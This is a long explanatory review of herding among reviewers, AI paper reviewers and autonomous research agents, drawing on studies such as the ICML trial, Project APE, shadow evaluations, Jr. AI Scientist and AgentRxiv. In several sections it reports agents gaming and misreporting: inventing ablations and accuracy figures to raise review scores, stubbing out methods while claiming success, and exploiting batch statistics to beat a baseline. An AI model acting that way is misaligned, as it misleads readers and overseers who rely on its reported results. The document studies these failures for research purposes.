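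Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their answers are 40, 60, 70, 90 and 140. The average is 80. After seeing this average, each person moves their estimate halfway towards it, so the answers become 60, 70, 75, 85 and 110. The spread has halved, but the average is still 80. An outsider would have more confidence in the average because the answers are closer together, even though it is no more accurate.

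Influence does not always do harm. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the first estimates are distributed. Deferring to one member may improve a group's estimates if that member is well informed, but makes them worse if the member is confident and mistaken.

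Online ratings are closer to crowd review. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site whose users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an artificial first vote and left the others alone. An artificial upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25%. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it.

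The asymmetry may not apply to referees. Users of the site tended to vote comments up, while reviewers of machine-written papers mostly give low scores, so an early criticism might do more damage to a paper than to a comment. The size of the effect also depends on how many people vote. UPI (2013) reports that users rated the comments 308,515 times, or about three times each, so a single false vote was a large share of a comment's total. A routine paper in a public repository would probably get fewer than three ratings.

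### The trial at ICML

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ICML referees follow whoever speaks first. As at NeurIPS, ICML referees write their reviews separately before they discuss the paper. The researchers chose 1,544 papers from ICML 2020 that seemed borderline and had received different scores. For a random half, they asked the most positive referee to start the discussion and then asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. They asked both referees each time so that the same people would take part and only the order would change. Neither the referees nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

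| | Most positive referee asked to start | Most negative referee asked to start |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Discussions the most positive referee started | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions the most negative referee started | 15% | 59% |
| First speaker's average initial score, out of 6 | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the average score of all referees | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
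| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The conference accepted slightly fewer papers in the first group. It would have accepted more if the referees had followed the first speaker. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. A large advantage for papers with a positive first speaker is therefore very unlikely. However, the requests did not always work, so actually changing the first speaker could have about twice the effect of asking for a change.

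Referees' scores moved closer together in both groups of the trial, and the first speakers moved towards the average like everyone else, so the trial does not show that referees ignore one another. The same thing happened in the example of the five estimates, where people agreed more without becoming more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study of hospital care by Hofer and colleagues that found the same problem. Pairs of reviewers agreed more with each other after talking, but no more than before with reviewers from other pairs.

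The ICML trial does not show what happens when an assertive or senior referee volunteers to speak first, either. In an earlier experiment by Weisband, a randomly chosen first speaker had much less influence than a self-selected one, although everyone in the random-choice group knew the choice was random. The ICML trial also compared only the two most extreme referees.

Most importantly, every ICML referee wrote a review before seeing anyone else's, whereas a reviewer in the cascade model sees earlier verdicts before giving her own. ICML's procedure may therefore have prevented a cascade before the discussion began. The trial couldn't test this because it had no comparison group that skipped the independent reviews, so its result doesn't justify dropping them.

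### When AI reviewers read one another

Copies of a language model already share some mistakes, and herding could add to them if each copy read the others' verdicts. Ding and colleagues treat failures of consensus among agents as a separate problem in their survey, but the tests of automated reviewers described so far can't show how common these failures are. The AI Scientist, for example, writes its five reviews separately, so herding could occur only when the model merges them.

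An AI reviewer that gives in to a confident author may also give in to a confident fellow reviewer. If three agents with the AAAI system's 36% miss rate made independent mistakes, all three would miss the same error less than 5% of the time. If the second and third always adopted the first one's verdict, the editor would still receive three reviews, but all three would miss the error 36% of the time.

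Developers could measure herding directly by planting errors in a set of papers and having each agent review some of them alone and others after reading a favourable review. Any extra errors missed in the second group would come from herding, since shared training would affect both groups equally. Developers should also try an unfavourable review of a sound paper, because an agent that copies only criticism would look careful in the first test.

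### Following others in the choice of topic

Researchers who herd may all be right and still leave an important question unstudied. Banerjee mentions academics who choose a topic because it is currently "hot". This can be sensible, since the topic may be popular because it is promising, and newcomers can use the others' data and methods. But while a proof checker or a rerun can expose a wrong verdict by reviewers who herd, neither can show that researchers should have studied something else.

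Researchers who follow one another to the same problem get diminishing returns. For example, 20 agents might choose between two equally valuable problems. An attempt on the first has a 10% chance of success, an attempt on the second has a 5% chance, and the attempts are independent. If all 20 agents choose the first problem, they have an 88% chance of solving it. If five of them switch, that chance falls to 79%, but the chance of solving the second rises from zero to 23%. The expected number of solved problems rises from 0.88 to 1.02. If the agents use the same model, their attempts probably overlap, and the 16th agent on the first problem adds even less.

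In a critique cited by Ding and colleagues, Bisht and colleagues argue that current research agents are biased in how they choose problems, and that training on people's preferences makes models' output less varied. If so, thousands of agents could crowd into the same topics without seeing one another's work.

#### The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project

The best data on whether agents do better in crowded fields come from Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation). David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs it to find out whether AI can evaluate the many public policies that nobody studies rigorously. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), Claude Code does most of the work, and other models write referee reports. The agents collect public data, analyse them and write complete papers. The lab releases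 everything, including the failures.

A language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at the time) then compares the papers in pairs with one another and with published papers from leading economics journals. The comparisons are blind to which papers an AI system wrote. The results feed into two ratings, Elo and TrueSkill. Elo, which is also used in chess, predicts the winner from the gap between two ratings. TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each rating is. To be cautious, the project ranks papers by their TrueSkill rating minus three times that uncertainty.

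Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, asked whether the AI papers win more often when they are close to existing research. He collected 1,674,731 English abstracts of economics papers published since 2000. Software turned each abstract into a list of numbers so that abstracts on similar subjects had similar lists. For each APE paper, he then found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

*S* = average of exp((*s* − 1) / *τ*),

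where *s* is the similarity to one of those abstracts (1 means identical) and *τ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With *τ* = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with 0.7 counts for only 0.05. A high *S*, which he calls literature support, means that many papers are very close by.

His regressions covered 928 AI papers and 41 human ones and adjusted for the number of matches and the share of AI opponents.

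| | Elo points for each standard deviation of literature support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 45.0 | 6.9 to 83.1 |
| Human papers | 10.8 | −34.3 to 56.0 |

The effect is modest. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point advantage raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. The average human paper was 480 points ahead of the average AI paper, so moving to a more familiar topic would close about a tenth of the gap.

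Zampa thinks the most likely explanation is that agents do better research where their training data contain more examples to follow. But the judge is also a language model and might rate familiar work higher. He argues against this because the human papers showed no clear benefit from familiarity. That comparison is weak because the confidence interval for the human papers includes 45, so their benefit could be as large as the AI papers'. His direct test of the difference between the two groups was statistically significant with TrueSkill but not with Elo. The human papers had also all been published in top journals, so they may be too uniformly good for their topic to make much difference.

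ResearchArena gives some reason to suspect the judge, because two of its agents did better in popular fields only when the reviewer could not see their files. But APE's judge had instructions to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which should have favoured unusual topics. To help settle the matter, economists who don't know the scores could grade a sample of papers from crowded and sparse areas.

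The study measures how well agents do on familiar topics, not how often they choose them, so it is evidence of an incentive to herd more than of herding itself. Developers who want a high rating have a reason to keep their agents close to the existing literature, but the project set out to study policies that nobody has evaluated, and those may be far from that literature.

### What the remedies would cost

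The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers record their first judgements before they see anyone else's. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. This remedy need not require more reading. In the example with readings that are 70% reliable, a cascade starts after about 2.5 reviewers on average. Having 11 reviewers vote separately would therefore use all their opinions, including the last eight or so that would be wasted if they judged the paper in turn.

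The main drawback of having reviewers work separately is delay, since nobody can use the results until the last review arrives. Reviewers may also repeat the same checks, or base a score on a misunderstanding that a colleague could have quickly cleared up. ICML deals with this by holding a discussion afterwards. A journal that does the same should keep the original scores, because the final ones will make the referees look more unanimous than they were. Independent judgements still don't help with flaws that every reviewer overlooks.

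A public site can't make all its readers judge a paper at once, but it can hide the score until enough of them have rated it, though none of the experiments tested such a delay. The music experiment supports hiding the counts altogether, and suggests that listing items in random order would reduce herding if the counts stay visible. Readers would then lose a quick way to find good papers, and a false result might circulate for longer without a warning.

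A threshold also works badly when ratings are scarce. The news site averaged three ratings per comment, so if it had required five before showing a score, it could have shown scores for at most about three in five comments. A better compromise might be to hide the verdicts but show specific evidence straight away, such as a failed rerun or an earlier paper with the same theorem, though somebody would have to read it. In the cascade model, shared evidence keeps improving later decisions after shared verdicts have stopped helping, which happens early.

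When reviewers choose their own papers, they may all choose the famous ones, and the volunteers for FARS left 26 papers without any review. A journal could spread attention more evenly by assigning papers at random among people qualified to judge them. But some papers would then go to a competent reviewer instead of the best one, and volunteers might quit if they got papers that bored them. Random assignment would also not prevent a cascade if reviewers could see earlier scores. Choosing the first speaker at random seems hardly worth the trouble, given the ICML result.

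A funder or developer could reserve some effort for topics that few others are studying. The journal that can review 60 papers a week might set aside six reviews for papers that have attracted no attention, and a company might reserve a tenth of its agents' runs for sparse areas of the literature. Some of that effort would go to questions that people have ignored for good reason. If Zampa is right about the agents, the papers would also be weaker on average and need more help from human experts, who are hardest to find in neglected fields. A low score from an automated judge would not show that the effort was wasted, because the judge may be one reason the topic looked unattractive.

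## How research agents revise their work after criticism

Reviews improve a paper only if whoever receives them responds well. Suppose a research agent tries six methods, all of which fail, and concludes that no method of this type can work. A reviewer objects that six failures don't prove this. The agent can narrow the claim to the six methods, test a seventh, change the question, or stop and report that it has no paper.

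Rewriting repairs the text. The paper becomes more honest, but readers still don't know whether a working method exists. To find out, somebody has to repair the research. Most serious objections allow either response, including these three, which experts made about papers in a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

| Objection | A repair to the text | A repair to the research |
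|---|---|---|
| A few failed attempts don't show that the task is impossible | Claim only that these attempts failed | Develop and test a new approach |
| The agent picked the personality traits it studied by hand | Admit this in the limitations section | Take the traits from an established scheme and rerun the experiments |
| The measure counts words typical of the text used in training | Call it a rough measure | Measure the trait in a way that doesn't rely on those words |

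### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One, whose authors included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The other, whose lead author was at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound when new data made the predictions much less accurate, and the alarm had to use something special about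 how such models work.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions through OpenClaw, a program that can run agents using different companies' models. Each agent had $3,000 of model credit, graphics processors and web access. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set the budgets. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable final draft.

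The agents had four sources of criticism. A subagent that saw only the finished PDF reviewed it using a NeurIPS form. The agents could also use the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and a paid service called refine.ink. Each agent had a $60 credit for one refine.ink review and instructions to use it, but only one agent did.

### How the agents responded

One review did lead to new research. The first blind review of the personality paper scored it 3 out of 10 and recommended rejection, and the agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had demanded. It later compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent then used nine hours of the extra day to test a new method on three graphics processors. The new method also failed, and the agent recorded the failure.

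These experiments made the paper more accurate but left it with little to contribute. David Africa, who graded it, wrote that it was unclear what problem the method solved, since the paper now basically conceded that the method was no better than the existing alternative.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Ten rounds of AI review and revision followed, each ending in a "Weak Reject". The agent ran extra checks and qualified its claims, but it never resumed its search for a detector.

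The AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that mattered to the experts. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent's own final review also noted that six unsuccessful statistics did not establish the claim. Africa thought the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the AI review of that paper called them the "friendliest possible case". But the AI reviews listed these problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It might help to require the reviewer to name the one fault that would justify rejection on its own, and the agent to address that fault before working on anything else.

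The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were far less favourable. Both agents cited the Stanford recommendation in their final reports.

Adding caveats may have made the personality paper worse. Africa found it "dense and heavily hedged" and gave it 1 out of 4 for clarity. The agent's own reviewer had complained about a 40-line passage that argued with hypothetical reviewers. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly, but gave it the lowest possible overall score.

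### The experts' grades

| | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

In his review of the TabPFN paper, Nguyen asked for tests on more real data but wrote that these alone would not change his score. He suggested that the paper needed a new way of detecting the problem.

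Both experts were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, and they said the early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. But Africa observed that after those hypotheses failed, the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so money was not the obstacle. They could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely used subagents to start again. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or became stuck on an early idea. The instructions may also have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper, so writing up a negative result was a natural way to finish. Repeating the experiment with agents that are allowed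 to stop without writing a paper would show how much this mattered.

### A second model and the limits of the evidence

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus was responsible, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another copy of the model reviewed the draft, and the program gave the agent the review and told it to keep working.

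This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. It found a real dataset with natural shifts, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, it contributed nothing new, and the AI reviewer kept rejecting its drafts. The research team made this assessment and does not report a score from Nguyen for the second paper.

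Two graded papers are too few to establish a success rate. An agent that satisfied the experts 80% of the time would fail twice in a row only 4% of the time, so the two rejections are fair evidence that this agent is not that good. But an agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. Before the experiment, 12 of the team's collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and the two rejections are consistent with their median estimate of 30%.

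The grading was not blind either. Both experts knew that an AI system had written the papers, and both had already answered the question in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which a blind referee could not have held against it, though he said he would leave this comment out of a real review. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent.

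Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, since some of the faults aren't a matter of taste. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review, and the inference from a few failures to impossibility is an error no matter who made it. In a fairer test, outside specialists would grade the agent's paper and a human one on the same question without knowing which was which.

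### When the agent invents the missing experiment

Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case. An earlier system handled criticism much worse.

Jr. AI Scientist, from the University of Tokyo, starts with a published paper and its code. It looks for a limitation, changes the method until it beats the original, and runs ablations to see which parts matter. A writing agent then drafts a paper from summaries of the results and revises it in three rounds. Part of the feedback in each round comes from the automated reviewers built for the AI Scientist.

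*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) found that the writing agent often made up new ablations when one of these reviewers said the existing ones were insufficient. The review score then went up. The experiments were over by this stage, so the agent could not run the missing tests. The reviewer saw only the manuscript and couldn't tell that the new results were false.

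The team told the writer not to invent data when a reviewer asked for an experiment it didn't have, and gave it more detailed and better-organised summaries of the real experiments. The summaries were particularly important because, without enough correct information, the writer kept inventing results despite the instruction. Even with both remedies, at least two of the three papers the team released described minor experiments that nobody had run.

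Choosing the draft with the highest review score would not have solved the problem. For one of the starting papers, the team selected a draft that DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer, had scored 6. Other drafts had scored 6.25 and 6.5, but the team found more false numbers and claims in them.

A real experiment can also make a paper look better without improving the research. One of the starting papers was about distinguishing images of known categories from unfamiliar ones. By convention, the test code processes the two types in separate batches. Jr. AI Scientist often tried adjusting the scores using statistics from the whole batch. Because every image in a batch was of the same type, those statistics reflected the type that the method was supposed to identify, and the improvement was false. Miyai and colleagues say an expert would spot this immediately, and none of the released papers used such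 a method. But the agent was instructed to keep changing the code until it beat the original, which rewards this kind of mistake.

Another research agent, AutoResearchClaw, checks its drafts for invented numbers. It records every value its experiments produce and rejects a draft if the abstract or results contain any other number. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the system on ten topics with and without this check, keeping the best of three attempts at each. With the check, three papers reached the acceptance score. Without it, five did, but three of those contained values that appeared in no experimental record. The check therefore raised the number of accepted papers without invented values from two to three.

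The agents in the shadow evaluations may have been more honest because they could still run experiments after a review. They also used a newer model and checked their subagents' work, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Being able to run more experiments at least gives an agent an honest way to answer a request for more evidence.

### Human guidance between stages

AutoResearchClaw has a procedure for backing out of a failed approach, which the agents in the shadow evaluations never did. After analysing an experiment, it decides whether to write up the result, refine the experiment, or record the failure and go back to choosing a hypothesis. It can refine up to ten times and change hypothesis up to twice.

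But the system makes this decision before it writes the paper. When its AI reviewers later criticise the draft, it revises the text, and the published procedure has no step for returning to the experiments. Objections that become obvious only once the paper is drafted therefore come too late to change the experiments. The system does at least refuse to write a paper if the experiments have produced no usable measurements.

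Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets people intervene earlier. It divides a project into a literature review, experiments and a report, and users decide how often to comment. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers reported that human participation at each stage improved quality. Volunteer PhD researchers assessed the system's output.

Liu and colleagues tried to find out which comments help. They ran AutoResearchClaw on ten topics with seven schedules of guidance:

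| When the system received guidance | Stages covered | Valid papers, of 10 | Accepted, of 10 | Average score of valid papers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Before the experiments only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiments only | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| At six key decisions | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
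| At every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

The paper's acceptance rates exclude failed runs, so it reports 87.5% for guidance at six key decisions, while its table implies 70% when failed runs are included. This approach has the highest acceptance rate with or without failed runs.

Early guidance changed the research. On one topic, it cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a manageable 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Late guidance mostly changed the text, by making the conclusions match the measurements. It did not help projects that had reached that point without usable data, which may be why only six of those papers were valid.

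The clearest example is a comparison of cross-validation methods, which estimate how well a model will perform on new data. Without guidance, the system compared eight methods and measured an error of zero for all of them. Its software flagged the identical results but carried on. The check for invented numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements, even though they couldn't show which method was best. In the guided run, the system had instructions to make sure the methods gave different results. It produced a usable comparison of nine methods, and its score rose from 4 to 8.

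That case is also a reason for caution, because the guidance named the problem that had ruined the other run, and an adviser new to the project might not have thought of it. The scores of 4 and 8 came from AutoResearchClaw's own quality check, not from an outside referee.

None of these runs used live human advisers. Liu and colleagues wrote the interventions in advance and used the same material at a given stage in every schedule that covered it. The experiment therefore tests the timing of prepared advice. A real person might misunderstand the project, miss a fault or get tired of answering questions.

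The result for guidance at every stage is puzzling, because that guidance covered the same six decisions and 17 other stages. Liu and colleagues think the extra interventions, which mostly approved the system's choice, added noise. With only ten topics, the difference between seven acceptances and five could also be due to chance. The improvement from two acceptances to seven is better evidence that guidance helps, though it would be more convincing if outside experts had graded the papers.

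### Platforms built for repeated revision

Some developers want to make this cycle the normal way of publishing. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform where people and AI systems can post papers, receive AI reviews and upload new versions. It also mentions aiXiv as another preprint platform for AI-generated research.

On AiraXiv, a research agent can upload a PDF, collect AI reviews and readers' comments, search for related papers, revise the manuscript and submit the new version, all without human involvement. The platform's own reviewer looks up relevant literature, scores the paper on seven qualities and suggests changes. The reviews are advisory, so a low score does not block publication. The cycle covers only the manuscript, and the agent decides whether to do any new research between versions.

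The platform handled submissions for ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists. Three AI reviewers assessed each of the 114 papers, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 26 of the 82 AI-generated papers (32%) and 16 of the 32 human-written ones (50%). A complete set of AI reviews took about ten hours on average, which left authors time to respond, and 22 of the submissions (19.3%) were revised at least once.

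The revised papers generally had higher AI scores than the originals, which Pan and colleagues treat as a sign of improvement. But no independent reviewer judged whether the papers had improved. Human experts decided which papers to accept, and Pan and colleagues do not report whether those experts preferred the new versions to the old ones. One of the three AI reviewers, DeepReviewer, had given higher scores to the less truthful drafts from Jr. AI Scientist. Two of DeepReviewer's developers also co-wrote the AiraXiv paper.

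The AI scores tended to be higher for papers that the experts accepted. This shows that the scores can distinguish between papers to some extent, but not that a rise in one paper's score means the research got better.

Scores can rise even when a paper hasn't changed. Suppose the average paper scores 4 and the scores from two AI reviews of the same version have a correlation of 0.6. A paper that first scored 2 would on average score 2.8 the second time (4 − 0.6 × 2), because part of its low score was bad luck. If authors with low scores were the most likely to revise, the revised papers as a group would seem to improve even if every author uploaded the same file again.

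A platform could correct for this by having its AI reviewers score a sample of unrevised papers twice. To learn whether the research had improved, it could give experts the old and new versions in random order, along with the code and logs, and ask which version better supports its claims. ICAIS had 22 revised papers, so it would have needed only 44 comparisons to get two opinions on each pair.

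## How reviews steer the choice of later projects

An author who gets a bad review usually revises the paper. A research agent, or the people who run it, can also respond by switching to another subject. A verdict can affect later work in four ways, some of which make a mistake harder to undo than others.

| Route | How the verdict affects later work | What it takes to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
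| Ranking | A system scores candidate projects and works on the best | Scoring them again |
| Shared findings | An agent stores its report where other agents will read it | Withdrawing the report and tracing the work that used it |
| Training | Developers train a model to produce work that scores well | Retraining the model |
| Human decisions | People change priorities, budgets or instructions | Somebody noticing, and changing their minds |

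### Ranking candidate projects

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a published method, lists the method's limitations and proposes ways around them. Software scores each idea for novelty, and the agent tries the most novel ones first on a small part of the benchmark. A second model, the critic, compares the results with those of the published method, then drops the idea, sends it back for adjustment or approves it for a full test. Later ideas draw on the record of successes and failures. When a simulated reviewer criticises the draft, the agent can run new experiments or go back and change the idea, which many earlier systems could not do.

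Nam and colleagues report that the agent beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. But the agent keeps an idea only if it wins on the full benchmark, so the same results seem to be used both to choose the winner and to measure the improvement. They also report that the papers scored above the average for accepted conference papers on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, but that tool barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones in the ResearchArena team's test.

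Choosing projects by score would overstate their quality even if the reviewer had no bias. Suppose each score is the project's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 of these standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to that score on average, so the winning project's true quality averages about 1.8.

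| Candidate projects | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality of the truly best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Picking by score is still much better than picking at random. Having more candidates brings a better winner, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its actual quality. The assumption of equal spread is plausible, given how much of the variation in NeurIPS scores came from reviewers' personal opinions.

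With two independent reviews of every project, the winner's average quality would rise to about 2.0 and its average score would fall to 3.1. Sending only the winner to a new reviewer would take fewer reviews. The new score would average 1.8, which matches the winner's actual average quality when each project gets one review. This wouldn't improve the choice, but it would give the developers a better estimate of the chosen project's quality.

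### Agents that read one another's reports

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduced a preprint server for research agents. In the main experiment, one automated laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row. Before each paper, it read five of its own earlier reports and five papers from arXiv. Its task was to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%.

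How impressive that is depends on the baseline:

| Condition | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini told to reason step by step | About 71% |
| Best methods from agents that could not read earlier reports | 73.4% and 73.8% |
| Best method from one laboratory reading its own reports | 78.2% |
| Three more runs of that kind, average | 77.4% |
| Three laboratories reading one another's reports, average | 78.7% |
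| The best of those three | 79.8% |

Access to earlier reports added around four points, because agents without it stopped improving after about ten papers. But those agents had to start from scratch every time, so the comparison mostly shows the value of memory. Reading other laboratories' work raised the score from 77.4% to 78.7%, a gain of six or seven problems out of 500. The three laboratories together cost $280, compared with $92 for one.

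Every method was also tested on the same 500 problems. On a test that size, chance alone shifts measured accuracy by about two percentage points. If 40 methods were all exactly as good as the plain prompt, the best would still look up to four points better. That figure is probably too high, because the methods tend to fail on the same problems. Luck could therefore explain the whole gain of the agents without reports, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of eight points.

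The better evidence comes from tests that weren't used to choose the method. With GPT-4o mini, the winning method raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical questions. But when Schmidgall and Moor tried it on five models, the average gain on MATH-500 was one point, and accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, fell slightly. The agents may have found a method that suits the model they experimented on. The stronger models also had less room to improve. A simple precaution would have been to choose methods using 250 of the MATH-500 problems and save the other 250 for a single final test.

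#### How a false report would spread

Some of the reports were wrong. The laboratory's software sometimes got rid of an error message by replacing the core of a method with a placeholder, or by printing realistic accuracy figures with no experiment behind them. In other cases, a planned method needed a setting that the chosen model did not allow, so the agent removed the setting and wrote the paper as if the method had worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that scoring made this worse, since the system wrote several drafts and kept the one its automated reviewer scored highest, and drafts that claimed better results probably got higher scores.

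People checked the code and output behind every accuracy figure in the published charts, but other agents could read a report as soon as it was on the server.

Suppose one report in ten is false and each new project reads five at random. About 41% of the projects will read at least one false report. If half of those carry the error over, and one project in ten still makes an error of its own, 28% of the next round's reports will be false. If the round after that reads only those reports, 47% of its own will be false. The real rates might be lower, because some agents would rerun the earlier method and notice the error, or higher, because agents looking for something to build on will prefer the reports with the most impressive numbers. A server could require a successful rerun before it lists a report, and record which reports each paper relied on, so that when a report is withdrawn, every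 later paper that depends on it can be flagged.

### Training a model on review scores

A model trained on review scores learns the reviewer's preferences and applies them in every project it works on afterwards. This is harder to undo than a false report, which can be deleted.

In 2024, Weng and colleagues introduced CycleResearcher, a system of two models. Schmidgall and Moor explain that one, CycleReviewer, learned to predict the scores of papers on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference reviews. The other, also called CycleResearcher, learned to write papers. According to *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), CycleReviewer's feedback then trains the writer through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

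In the selection example, the error was pure luck, which does not carry over to the next project, but a reviewer's taste for polish does. Suppose the score is quality plus polish plus luck, and each round of work starts from the previous winner. The next round keeps the winner's quality and polish, and on average the lasting gain is split between them in proportion to their variances. If drafts vary twice as widely in polish as in quality, polish has four times the variance and makes up four-fifths of the lasting gain. A ratio like that seems plausible because an agent can rewrite a paper in minutes, while a better experiment may take days. Once quality stops improving, the score can keep rising through polish alone.

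A reviewer model trained on human scores also learns to miss what human reviewers miss, so its rewards would not teach the writer model to avoid flaws that show up only in the code. A high score from CycleReviewer is therefore weak evidence that a paper by CycleResearcher is good. Developers could score papers from before and after training with a second reviewer model that played no part in it, and have experts compare the papers with access to the experiment files. If only the scores from the reviewer used in training went up, the writer model would have learned to produce what that reviewer scores highly.

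Jha and colleagues would not let any AI reviewer have the final say. They also want developers to check AI reviewers' verdicts for drift and systematic bias. These checks matter more when the verdicts shape another model.

### Automated research as fuzz testing

All three routes become less reliable when one score both guides the work and certifies the result. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating guidance from certification, as software testers already do.

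A *fuzzer* looks for bugs by running a program on enormous numbers of slightly altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so crashes alone give almost no guidance on what to try next. Modern fuzzers also record coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input reaches. To guide the search, they keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further, and they use a separate check to detect bugs.

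Automated research would work the same way. After each experiment, the agent would get an easily measured sign of progress, such as whether the result ruled out an explanation, and use it to design the next experiment, instead of producing many complete attempts and keeping the best. Only the final claim would go through the protected check, which might be a hidden test, a replication or an independent review.

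He and colleagues tried this on DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds in which an agent has to work out the laws of motion. In 31 earlier runs, they had found two common failures. Some agents submitted a law that didn't fit their own data. Others had a wrong law that fitted all their data, because they had only experimented under conditions where it makes the same predictions as the right one.

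They therefore showed the agent, after every experiment, how far its current law was from the data, relative to the noise, and what range it had explored for each setting. The agent had to comment on both before continuing.

In a world with three hidden types of particle, the agent tried 12 laws without the readings and 12 with them. Without the readings, its fitting error stayed above 20 times the noise level, and its explanation scored 0.4, below the required 0.75. With them, it noticed in the fourth round that its law was still far off, so it stopped collecting similar data and tested whether the particles differed. The final error was about twice the noise level, and the explanation scored 1.0.

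This is one pair of runs, and He and colleagues call it "an existence proof, not an evaluation". Two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, and having to stop and comment may have helped regardless of what the readings contained. The paper's abstract nonetheless calls feedback, rather than the ability to generate ideas, the central bottleneck in automated research, a claim that one example can't establish.

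The paper lists three findings that would settle the matter. With the agent, task and budget held fixed, progress signals should predict which results pass the protected check. Searches that use these signals should confirm more discoveries than repeated attempts do for the same money, and reporting only results that pass the check should reduce false discoveries. Nobody has yet run these comparisons.

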